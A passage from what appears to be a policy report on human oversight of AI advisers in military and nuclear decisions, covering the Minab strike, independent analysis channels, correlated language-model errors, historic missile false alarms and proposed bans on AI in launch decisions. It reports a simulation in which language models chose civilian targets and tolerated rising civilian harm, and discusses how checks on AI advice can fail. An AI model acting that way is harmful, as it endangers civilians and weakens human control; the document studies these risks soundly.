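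AI's part in the strike is still unclear. In October, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human made the final decision, but the Pentagon still had not published its inquiry. Bloomberg's report doesn't necessarily contradict the officials who blamed human error, since software that draws on an outdated database can recommend an outdated target. According to Egypt Independent, a US official also said the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

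### Making the check shorter

Matching the check to the risk can reduce delay. If a tenth of an AI adviser's recommendations need 20 minutes of checking and the rest need one minute, the average is 2.9 minutes, compared with 20 if every recommendation gets the longer check. The Cove's article suggests requiring a second person to approve an AI-recommended strike only if the risk to civilians is above a set level or the recommendation comes from an ally's system. Each unit would also set a maximum delay for the second approval. For urgent strikes, a shorter checklist would replace the full spoken exchange between operator and commander.

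In a crisis, the amount of review before sign-off could sensibly depend on whether leaders can undo the action. An officer might need only a quick read to approve a suggestion to call an ally, while a recommendation to strike an airfield would need a full source check.

People may misjudge which advice needs extra review. A rule that called for it only when the expected civilian harm was high could have missed Minab, because the database described a naval base. The age of the intelligence would have been a better trigger there. Letting an AI adviser rate its own recommendations is also risky. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises with three models that are now old, and all three chose civilian targets. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. Across the simulations, the models accepted more civilian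 harm in the later turns than in the early ones. Newer models may do better, but a model that tolerates too much harm is likely to underrate the risk of its own advice.

Governments can also approve sets of options in advance, as the US military does with the nuclear plans in the president's "football". For example, lawyers, diplomats and planners could spend weeks preparing possible responses to a blockade. During a blockade, the AI adviser would help choose a response, and the officer would only have to confirm that the conditions it was designed for still held. This could cut review from hours to minutes.

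Prepared options go out of date, though, and the Iranian target list was a prepared set. Each option needs an expiry date and a short list of facts to confirm before use. An option nobody has reviewed for years should go back for a full check, however urgent the situation feels. Preparing options also helps little in a crisis nobody foresaw, when leaders may most want an AI adviser to suggest something new.

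Displays can save time by showing the evidence first. Much of the time spent on a source check can go to finding sources that the system has already recorded. A screen could show the three most important reports, with their dates, before the recommendation. For Minab, a line giving the age of the newest intelligence would have taken a second to read. The officer would also see the evidence before the AI's conclusion could influence how they read it, much as Kahn and colleagues' participants looked at each aircraft before hearing any advice.

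The Cove's article proposes a spoken equivalent. An operator would state the recommendation, the AI's confidence score, the model's name and the origin of the data, and the commander would acknowledge each one before authorising the strike. The article's scenario gives a commander 90 seconds to decide, with 30 seconds for legal advice. That leaves very little time for checking, and the article treats such short deadlines as something commanders already face. It also drafts five questions for the legal officer, which allows six seconds for each question and its answer. Because the operator reads out the recommendation first, the commander also loses the advantage of seeing the evidence before the AI's conclusion.

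Good displays won't help if people can ignore them, and the alerts that CNN's sources described were already in the software. A stricter design would block a target with old intelligence until someone checked the intelligence or gave a reason for going ahead. That would take a few seconds for one target but a long time for hundreds. Commanders in a hurry might paste the same reason into every box, so someone above them would have to read a sample of the reasons.

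Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Software could compare satellite pictures of 1,000 sites far faster than a small team could, so people would examine only the sites that had changed. But if the software that verifies a target uses the same outdated records as the software that proposed it, both can make the same mistake.

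## Independent analysis channels

A second opinion helps only if it can be right when the first one is wrong, so an independent analysis channel produces its assessment without using the AI adviser's output.

Two channels are statistically independent if an error in one does not change the chance of an error in the other. If two independent channels are each wrong one time in ten, both will be wrong together one time in 100. Real channels usually share something, and an error in what they share can mislead both.

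### Degrees of independence

The times below are rough estimates for a short assessment:

| Second channel | What it shares with the AI adviser | Errors it can catch | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A second prompt to the same model | Training and sources | Random slips and some effects of wording | Seconds |
| Another company's model | Much of the training data, and usually the same reports | Some of the first model's misreadings | Seconds to minutes |
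| A human team that has not seen the AI's output | Usually the same reports | Most misreadings, but not false reports | Half an hour to days |
| A different type of sensor | Little except the event itself | False or faulty reports | Depends on when it can detect the event |

Even a human team can be less independent than it looks, because its members may rely on the same source. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US intelligence agencies agreed that the country had mobile biological weapons laboratories. Their belief rested largely on one informant, codenamed Curveball, who had made the story up. More analysts reading the same reports would probably have reached the same conclusion.

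AI can also narrow what the second team sees. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes systems that show commanders one best option and filter out the rest. A team that receives only the reports the AI adviser selected can check the adviser's reasoning but won't notice what the adviser left out. The team therefore needs its own access to the original material, even if it has time to read only a sample.

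### How often language models make the same mistake

Asking a second company's model is the quickest option that looks independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how different such models are by counting how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong had picked the same wrong answer. In a set of 71 models, pairs matched 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a set of 349 models answering questions with more options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

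When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they came from the same company. More accurate models also matched more often, even when they came from different companies, which is a problem for a government that wants two good models for independent analysis. One Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

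Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since a tempting wrong answer attracts people as well as models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) accounts for this by using other models' mistakes to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. Pairs of its 38 models still failed together more often than expected.

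Tieman and Markou also found a way to choose less similar pairs of models. They compressed the models' answers to open-ended prompts and adjusted for the characters each model used. A compression program stores repeated patterns once, so two texts with the same patterns take up less room together. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. A government could run this test before a crisis without seeing inside either model. However, the relationship between text similarity and shared failure is fairly weak, and they didn't test whether combining dissimilar models gives better answers.

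Confidence is a poor guide to which shared answers are wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 hard science questions. All four got six of them wrong and were highly confident in the wrong answers they shared. The sample is too small to show how common this is.

A majority vote can hide the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), failing models chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Showing a leader that one model disagrees would therefore be better than reporting only the winning answer, although someone would then have to check whether the dissenting model is right.

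Shared errors weaken a check, as an invented example shows. Suppose two models each get 10 questions in 100 wrong, and each question has three wrong answers. If their errors were independent, they would agree on a wrong answer about once in 300 questions. Suppose instead that both are wrong on five questions in 100 and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the rate in Kim and colleagues' first set. They would then agree on a wrong answer in three questions in 100. Comparing their answers would still reveal seven of the first model's ten errors, so the second model would be a useful check, but a much weaker one than a truly independent model.

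All these measurements come from test questions with known answers. Intelligence assessments are longer and vaguer, and nobody has published a comparable error rate for them.

### The time a second channel takes

If the second channel starts after the first finishes, staff wait for the full time of both. If they start together, staff wait only for the slower one, plus any time needed to reconcile different conclusions.

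As an illustration, suppose an AI-assisted assessment takes 20 minutes and a separate human one takes 45. They disagree 20% of the time, and reconciling them takes 60 minutes. With the channels in parallel, the average added delay is

(45 − 20) + 0.2 × 60 = 37 minutes

| Arrangement | Delay if they agree | Delay if they disagree | Average delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In parallel | 25 minutes | 85 minutes | 37 minutes |
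| One after the other | 45 minutes | 105 minutes | 57 minutes |

The average could mislead a planner. A government with an hour of slack could absorb the average delay of 37 minutes, but one decision in five would be 25 minutes late. The channels are also more likely to disagree in a crisis, when the evidence is ambiguous. If they disagreed half the time, the average delay in the parallel case would rise to 55 minutes.

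Analysis channels that are more independent will tend to take more time, because their conclusions differ more often and have to be reconciled. Two prompts to one model rarely need reconciling because their answers rarely differ on anything important. But a check that never differs from the first assessment is worthless, even if it is fast, because it can't catch errors.

Most of the worst-case delay comes from reconciliation. Staff could stop it after 15 minutes and give the leader both views, with a sentence on why they differ. In the parallel case, the maximum delay would fall from 85 minutes to 40 and the average to 28. The leader would have to spend some time weighing the two views, but would know that the question was still open.

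### Confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor

Missile warning is the longest-running test of such a channel. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators on the system's failures, explains how it works. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's motor, and ground radars then track the missile. Engineers call this "dual phenomenology" because the two sensors detect different physical effects. Sunlight might cause a satellite to report a rocket flame, but it would not produce a radar track.

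Russia has described a similar rule. In 2006 its mission to the United Nations said that neither Moscow nor Washington would consider using nuclear weapons on the basis of a single source or system, according to RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster.

The second sensor takes time because a missile must rise above the horizon before a radar can detect it. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) puts the warning time at 25 to 30 minutes for the US satellites of the 1970s and about 15 for the older northern radars. Waiting for those radars to confirm a long-range attack could therefore take 10 to 15 minutes of a 30-minute flight, which would barely fit into the launch-under-attack timeline. Coastal radars would detect missiles from nearby submarines sooner, but those missiles also arrive sooner.

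Recognizing a false alarm can be much quicker. If a screen shows hundreds of missiles in flight, satellites should already have detected them, so the lack of a satellite detection is immediate evidence against an attack. The lack of a radar detection isn't evidence against an attack until the missiles should have come into the radar's view.

Crews practiced this often. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, they held 3,703 routine conferences on sensor readings, nearly seven a day, and another 147 on possible threats to North America. They called the more senior "threat assessment conference" only four times. The one in March 1980 concerned a real Soviet missile test whose possible paths included Alaska and part of Oregon. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the conference ended after five minutes, once the crews knew that the missiles had landed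 in the Soviet Union.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, simulated data showing a huge Soviet attack got into the live computers of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD). The satellites and radars were working normally and showed no attack. According to Defense Secretary Harold Brown's account, attached to Odom's White House memo *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), officers saw anomalies within 60 seconds and judged the attack false in less than six minutes. An Air Force history note, *November 9, 1979*, gives eight minutes.

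The margin may have felt smaller in the White House. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, wrote that national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning President Carter when he heard that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates set the episode at three in the morning, but Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* puts the November alarm shortly before 9 a.m., so some detail of the story is probably wrong.

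A faulty chip caused the next alarms. NORAD constantly sent other command posts the number of incoming missiles, normally zero, and the chip randomly replaced some zeros with twos. In *False Missile Alert* (1980), Secretary of Defense Brown told Carter that on 28 May, Strategic Air Command, which ran US bombers and land-based missiles, saw 2,020 missiles on its screen while another post saw 9,000. The numbers vanished after six seconds, before anyone acted.

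On 3 June, Strategic Air Command's screen showed two missiles, then 200. The command sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines within about two minutes. The command posts could see some sensor data directly, and that data showed no missiles. The readings on their screens also contradicted each other and followed no plausible pattern of attack. Officers soon concluded that the readings were false, but the threat conference did not end until 32 minutes after the first one.

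*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs that half hour from declassified documents. In one account, NORAD gave the all-clear after three minutes, but the Pentagon's duty officer called a conference 11 minutes later and raised it to a threat conference ten minutes after that. Hart and Goldwater thought he did this to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The 2023 article argues that this explanation is too generous and attributes the escalation to checklists that had no step for distrusting the screen. The second channel had supplied the answer early, and most of the delay came from procedures for acting on it.

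The error returned on 6 June. NORAD rejected it within four minutes, but Strategic Air Command kept its crews on alert for 17 minutes. Afterwards, under most conditions, officers there had to compare NORAD's figures with the direct sensor data before sending crews to their aircraft. NORAD, which had been unable to see what it was sending to the other posts, also added a screen that showed it.

### Five missiles in September 1983

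On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five missile launches from the United States. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, looked for confirmation. According to Chatham House, a London think tank, readings from other satellites in the same system matched the warning. The satellites all used the same type of sensor, so their agreement was weak evidence.

Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that a separate group of operators had registered no missiles, but that they were "only a support service" and his instructions gave priority to the computer. He reported a malfunction anyway. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and the system's highest possible reliability rating seemed suspicious. He put the odds of a real attack at 50–50. The BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* recounts that he was sure the alarm was false only 23 minutes later, when nothing had landed.

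Sunlight reflecting off high clouds probably caused the false alarm. The Soviet Union apparently responded by adding a satellite that watched the same missile fields from another direction (Forden, Podvig and Postol, *False alarm, nuclear danger*, 2000). Sunlight could not dazzle both satellites at once. A second channel of the same type can therefore help if designers know which error they want to avoid.

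| Alarm | Time to resolve | What resolved it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 November 1979 | Under 6 or 8 minutes, depending on the account | No launches on satellites or radars |
| 28 May 1980 | 6 seconds | The false numbers disappeared |
| 3 June 1980 | 32 minutes to end the conference | No launches on the sensors, and inconsistent screens |
| 6 June 1980 | 4 minutes to end the conference, 17 to end the bomber alert | No launches on the sensors |
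| 26 September 1983 | About 23 minutes until Petrov was sure | His judgment, then the absence of explosions |

*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) gives good reasons to doubt the BBC's claim that Soviet retaliation was almost certain if Petrov had reported an attack. Soviet leaders could have prepared their forces to receive a launch order, but they would normally have waited for nuclear explosions on their territory before giving one. They could wait for that confirmation because they had planned for heavy losses. One Soviet document suggests that only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive an attack, and that these could still destroy 80 targets.

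### Multiple advocacy and competing teams

Sensors can show whether missiles are flying, but not whether a blockade is wiser than an air strike. The political scientist Alexander George proposed "multiple advocacy" for such policy choices in 1972. Advisers with different views argue their cases in front of the president, and a neutral official ensures each gets a fair hearing. George set three conditions: no adviser should have a large advantage in influence, skill, information or staff; the president or a close aide must oversee the debate; and there must be enough time for it.

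The third condition requires some time, so the speed objection is partly right, but the time need not be long. According to Robert Kennedy's memoir, during the Cuban missile crisis supporters of a strike and of a blockade wrote separate papers, exchanged them, criticised each other's work and revised their own, mostly in one day. That would be impossible during a missile attack, but President Kennedy had time for it in 1962.

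An AI adviser could upset the balance that George wanted. If one department's staff can produce a polished paper in minutes and another's can't, the first department may win because it has better tools. Petrov's support group had a related problem, which was that its view carried no official weight.

It is quicker to appoint a devil's advocate, someone who argues against the favoured option whatever their own view. The evidence that this helps is mixed. In a 1986 experiment by Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan, groups that used either a devil's advocate or two opposing plans made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus, but their members were less satisfied. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers found in 2001 that people who really disagreed stimulated better thinking than people playing the part. Both studies used small groups with no lives at stake.

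Governments can also ignore a formal dissenter. Israel's military intelligence set up a devil's advocate unit after the surprise attack of 1973, and Hamas still surprised the country in October 2023. An AI system told to argue the other side has a similar weakness, since everyone knows it would have objected to any conclusion. It could still list objections within seconds for people to check.

Competing teams can be wrong too. In 1976 the CIA let outside experts, known as Team B, challenge its estimates of Soviet strategy using the same intelligence. Team B was more alarmed than the agency and often less accurate. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, more than twice the real number. When it found no evidence of a new way to detect submarines, it suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one in secret. Critics of the official estimate had chosen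 members who largely shared their views, so the team's disagreement with the agency was predictable.

### Doubt when action is urgent

Crews had coped well with bad data, but Senators Hart and Goldwater asked whether they could have handled a real attack that began with bad data. An enemy could feed false information to one channel to try to make officials waste time comparing it with the other. Staff could also learn to ignore warnings if the channels disagreed repeatedly, a danger that Brown raised with Carter.

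In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, Winnefeld (2019) warns that a president in doubt may fail to answer a real attack or may respond to a false one. Winnefeld, a former NORAD commander, expects such doubt to be common because he saw it in many exercises.

A second channel is meant to reveal disagreement. If two assessments conflict, the evidence is uncertain or one of them is mistaken. Removing the second leaves the leader just as likely to be wrong but less likely to know it. In 1979, satellite data contradicted the attack shown on NORAD's screens, which let officers stop their response.

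This reply is persuasive when the second channel is good and there is time to use its answer, but weaker when the channel is often wrong. In the invented example of two models, the models would disagree on 12 questions in 100, and the first would be right on five of those 12. A leader who stopped at every disagreement would often stop unnecessarily. Officials need to know how often the second channel has been right as well as what it concludes, which is another reason to test both channels before a crisis.

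They can also agree in advance what to do if a disagreement is unresolved when time runs out. While others checked the warning, Strategic Air Command started its bombers' engines, a step that protected the aircraft and was easy to reverse. Such steps carry some risk because an adversary may notice them and respond. On 3 June the threat conference itself triggered precautions, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off during an alarm that officers already believed was false.

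Winnefeld wants the president to have a similar choice, which is to order retaliation a few hours later with submarines, bombers and any surviving land-based missiles. The president could cancel the order if no warheads arrived, and it would stand if an attack killed the president. The drawback is that a real attack would destroy silo missiles before they could be launched. This option would let a president act without first determining which sensor was right.

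Leaders can also act while a disagreement remains. Before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, a leading CIA analyst put the chance that he was in the compound at about 95%. A separate team reviewed the evidence, and one of its estimates was as low as 40%. President Obama heard both views and ordered the raid. Bin Laden was there, so the second team had been too doubtful.

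## Bans on AI in launch decisions

Sign-off rules and second channels control how people use AI advice, whereas a ban keeps the AI out altogether. People who want to keep AI out of nuclear decisions may mean any of three rules:

- A launch ban: no AI may order or carry out a launch.
- An advice ban: no AI may advise leaders on whether to launch.
- A warning ban: no AI may process the sensor data that tells leaders an attack is coming.

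The time costs below are rough estimates, measured against a process that uses AI for the work in question:

| Ban | What it removes | Who does the work instead | Time given up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Launch | A computer's power to fire without a person | The president and the launch crews | The minutes a person takes to decide |
| Advice | AI-written options, forecasts and recommendations | Commanders and planners | Little in a missile attack, perhaps hours in a slower crisis |
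| Warning | AI that sorts sensor readings and identifies attacks | Officers using conventional software | Perhaps a few minutes |

These bans add no steps to a launch decision, so they make it no slower than it was before AI. The objection that they slow decisions can therefore only be about time that AI could have saved.

### What a launch ban costs

In the United States, people already make and carry out launch decisions. Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*, a report on a debate at a Washington think tank, explains that the president gives verbal orders that pass down a chain of officers, and that there is no nuclear "button". A ban on AI in launch decisions leaves that chain unchanged.

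A computer that fired as soon as it detected an attack would save six and a half minutes in the launch-under-attack timetable by skipping the president's briefing and deliberation. But the president uses those minutes to judge whether the attack is real and how to answer it, and neither side in the debate wanted to give up that judgment. The rest of the ban, which stops AI from carrying out the order, adds even less delay, because ordinary software can transmit a short message and the crews' checklist takes little more than a minute.

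### Retaliation after the leaders are dead

The most serious argument against a launch ban is that a first strike might kill the president or cut the links to the missile crews, so that leaders could not order retaliation. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States might need an automated response system based on AI, because hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles leave so little time to react. An enemy who knew that retaliation was certain would have less reason to strike. Guaranteed retaliation could also give leaders more time, since they would not have to fire on a warning that might be false.

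The Soviet Union built a system on this logic, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, describe how it worked once someone had switched it on:

1. Radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors watched for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
2. If they detected one, the system checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership.
3. If the link was dead, it gave launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.

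A person still made the final choice, so a system like this could comply with a launch ban. It also waited for an explosion before doing anything. It was meant to ensure that somebody could order retaliation, and a few minutes' delay would have mattered little.

Governments can also solve the problem by delegating launch authority. Schwartz and Horowitz note that US presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan authorized military commanders to launch in various circumstances. An officer might act without good reason, but can at least ask whether the readings make sense. The case for automation is weaker for the United States, with its submarines, than for a country that expects to lose most of its forces or its leaders in a first strike. According to the outline of ChinaTalk's podcast episode *Nukes and AI*, Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States doesn't.

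Full automation would give up the protection that Petrov provided in 1983, when he distrusted his computer. It would also give enemies and third parties a reason to tamper with the sensors or the software. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games in which some teams could hack their opponent's nuclear command system. Many did so, and in one scenario between 11% and 21% of the teams with this ability launched a nuclear attack. The games did not test automated launch, but they suggest that a weakness in a nuclear command system can tempt an opponent to act.

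### Do automated threats work better?

A state might also automate its weapons to frighten others. If Russia threatened a nuclear attack on NATO, the alliance might doubt the threat because it could retaliate. A leader who handed the launch decision to a computer would find it harder to back down, which might make the threat more believable. Thomas Schelling, the economist who developed this idea, compared it to a game of chicken in which one driver throws the steering wheel out of the car.

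Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea in three survey experiments in Britain, with 800 members of the public in September 2023, about 1,060 in February 2024 and 117 members of Parliament in October 2024. Everyone read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. Respondents then read that he had explicitly threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In one version of the threat, Putin would decide whether to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically when Russia's sensors detected NATO's attack. Members of the public read one version, and the MPs read both in random order.

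In the first experiment, people put the chance of a nuclear attack about 12 percentage points higher when AI controlled the launch than when Putin did, and the risk of an accidental launch more than 13 points higher. When AI was in control, 20% strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 10.9% when Putin was.

The second experiment dropped a sentence stating that a computer would make the final decision. The automated threat was still more believable, but its effect on willingness to defy Russia was no longer statistically significant.

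The averages for the MPs were:

| Measure | Vague warning | Explicit threat, Putin decides | Explicit threat, AI launches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estimated chance of nuclear use if NATO defies Russia | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to defying Russia, on a 7-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Estimated chance of an accidental launch | Not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The MPs found the automated threat no more believable than the human one, and the small difference in accident risk could easily be chance. But the share willing to defy the automated threat was about 9 percentage points lower, a difference of roughly ten MPs in the sample. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or thought it would be easier to justify to voters a decision to back down.

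In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) summarise the study as finding that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. That summary fits the first experiment better than the other two, and the MPs are the group closest to real decisions.

The surveys also made the threat easier to believe than it would be in reality. Respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order and, in the automated version, that the system was on. Real agencies would struggle to learn whether the software contained a hidden override. Respondents also didn't have to face the consequences of their choice or allies demanding help.

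Even if the effect is real, it is a poor reason to reject a launch ban. The threat is stronger because the machine might fire when its owner doesn't want it to, and a faulty sensor could then start a nuclear war over Estonia. In the first experiment, explicit threats of either kind also increased support for British military spending, compared with the vague warning. Schwartz and Horowitz don't recommend automated launch, and they suggest international limits on it. Their findings show that a launch ban might reduce an aggressive state's bargaining power, but don't show that it would slow anyone's decisions.

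### AI advice on whether to launch

How much an advice ban slows a decision depends on how much the ban covers. A narrow ban would stop an AI adviser from recommending for or against a launch, or from ranking the nuclear options. During a missile attack, this would save or lose very little time. The plans already exist, the briefing may last only 30 seconds, and if AI advice were allowed, a president would have to spend some of the remaining minutes weighing it against the opinions of the people on the call.

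AI could save more time in a regional war. Suppose an adversary had used one nuclear weapon, and planners needed six hours to work out alternatives to the prepared plans, or two hours with AI. A ban would then add four hours. The president would probably have hours or days to decide, so the delay would matter but would rarely make a decision impossible. Planners could also use AI for fuel, weather and flight times while people compared the options.

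A wide ban would exclude any AI-made material from the advice a president receives, which could greatly delay a decision. Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI in intelligence, conventional weapons and planning can shape a nuclear decision without the leader knowing. He names language models and Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the Maven system, as possible routes. Under a wide ban, staff might have to find every AI-assisted assessment during the crisis and redo it by hand. This could take days because AI is already in use across US military headquarters.

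Shanahan proposes that officials should at least have to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. With a label, the president's advisers would know which claims to question, and adding it would take almost no time. He warns that "there may be no time to question how AI shaped the intelligence" in a real crisis, so analysts would need to ask most of the questions beforehand.

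### Minutes that AI could add to a warning

The objection that bans cost time is strongest against a ban on AI in missile warning. In the debate that Breaking Defense covered, Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official who has also worked for the defence company Anduril, argued that AI could "expand the decision space" for leaders. She pointed out that every minute officers spend working out what is happening leaves the president a minute less to decide. Mineiro thinks the United States should use AI if it can recognise missiles and calculate their paths sooner.

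AI could give the president much more time to decide. If officers need four minutes to interpret the readings and agree that they show an attack, and AI does the same work in one, the president would have nine minutes instead of six. In an attack from a nearby submarine, the warning staff have only three and a half minutes, so without those three extra minutes the president might not get a useful briefing at all.

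AI might also prevent the emergency. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, written for Chatham House, Messmer (2025) thinks that faster and fuller analysis of sensor data could give leaders more time to de-escalate. A system that quickly traced a false alarm to sunlight on clouds or a faulty chip would spare them an unnecessary decision. It might also detect a real attack that tired officers had missed.

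AI can't shorten every delay, however. If officers need radar to confirm an attack that another type of sensor has detected, they must wait until the missile rises above the radar's horizon. Ordinary software and better communications could shorten some other delays, even under a ban on AI in warning. Breaking Defense describes operations centres where staff type in data by hand or read it to each other over secure phones, and US nuclear command systems used floppy disks until 2019.

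### When checking uses up the minutes

Paul Scharre, who led the working group that set the Pentagon's policies on autonomous weapons, opposed Mineiro in the debate. He argued that no one has the data to train an AI system for nuclear war, because there has never been a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons. Such a system might work well through years of peace and fail in its first real crisis, after officers had learned to trust it.

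Scharre also said that AI can't adapt to new situations, which is too sweeping now that models have become much better at unfamiliar problems. His point about data still holds, but more for some tasks than others. Missile tests and space launches provide real examples of rocket flames and flight paths, and engineers can simulate many more. Nobody has comparable data on how a large attack would look through damaged sensors, or on what an enemy leader intends. An enemy could also feed the system false readings, and AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes that making AI resistant to such manipulation has proved very difficult.

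Officers would therefore have to check any AI warning of an attack, and checking matters more because real attacks are rare. Around 1980, US crews were holding about 2,500 routine conferences on sensor readings a year. If an AI system mistook one such reading in 1,000 for an attack, and the chance of a real attack was one in 100 each year, it would raise about 250 false alarms for every real attack. People with the same error rate would raise just as many, and a president could not treat a warning from either as reliable.

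Checking could use up all the time the AI had saved:

| Arrangement | Minutes until officers have a checked answer |
| --- | --- |
| Officers interpret the readings without AI | 4 |
| AI takes one minute, then officers repeat the work | 5 |
| AI and officers work at the same time | 4 |
| AI takes one minute and shows the readings behind its answer, which officers check in another minute | 2 |

These times are invented, but they show that warning software saves time only if people can check its answer faster than they could reach their own. Mineiro's argument depends on this. Messmer doubts that people can do so with neural networks, which find patterns in data and often provide no explanation for their results. Software that follows fixed rules gives the same answer each time, and engineers can trace how it got there. A ban on only neural networks in warning systems would keep the faster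 parts of the older software.

Officers who skipped the check would keep all three minutes but might pass on a false warning of attack. An opaque system could therefore look fast in exercises because crews had stopped questioning it. No published test compares the time AI saves in nuclear warning with the time people need to check it, so neither Mineiro nor Scharre can prove the case.

### What governments have promised

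Most official commitments concern the launch ban. In a 2022 paper, France, the United Kingdom and the United States told the United Nations that they would keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" could cover advice and early warning. But a promise to involve people doesn't exclude AI, and Shanahan notes that the paper doesn't mention AI. He adds that the US State Department put the same language in a draft of its declaration on military AI but left it out of the final version.

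In November 2024, US president Joe Biden and Chinese president Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement isn't binding, and it leaves both countries free to use AI in warning, planning and advice. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* calls it "low-hanging fruit", because leaders were unlikely to hand that decision to a machine anyway. The agreement appears to remain in place under Donald Trump, as speakers on a Lawfare podcast in mid-2026 knew of no move by him to withdraw from it.

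US law is slightly more specific. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. According to the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, these include checks that an order is authentic and "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". This wording covers the crews who carry out an order as well as the president. The section doesn't exclude AI from warning systems, and Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop it, confirms in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the policy allows such use.

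Section 1638 states a policy but does not directly forbid anything. A Senate bill would go further by prohibiting the Pentagon from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*. As summarised there, the bill would not limit the use of AI in warning or advice.

The UN General Assembly first addressed the subject on 1 December 2025, in Resolution 80/23. The resolution demands "human control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology" (*NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). This covers more of the process than the Biden–Xi statement, but it accepts that the systems may contain AI. The United Nations reported that the vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and that France, Israel, North Korea, Russia,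 the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* adds that the nuclear weapons states all opposed the resolution or abstained, so China must have abstained.

The General Assembly can't bind its members, and the nuclear-armed states remain outside the main effort to tighten the rules. At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on those states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine boycotted the conference, according to *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press story published by 95.5 WSB.

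Schwartz and Horowitz list China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States as having committed to limit AI in nuclear command. Russia is not on the list, though the Soviet Union built the best-known semi-automatic system. Governments may also interpret the existing commitments differently. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, finds little clarity on national positions or on terms such as "human in the loop" and "meaningful human control".

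### Where AI is already in use

In March 2026, the head of US Strategic Command said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission because they help it analyse large streams of data, according to Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). Scharre and Depp seem to describe less reliance on AI in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026). They think nuclear operations are a lower priority than other military uses of AI, though the Pentagon is adding AI to the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems. Both accounts may be right, because the command's analysts could depend on AI before anyone connects it to missile warning.

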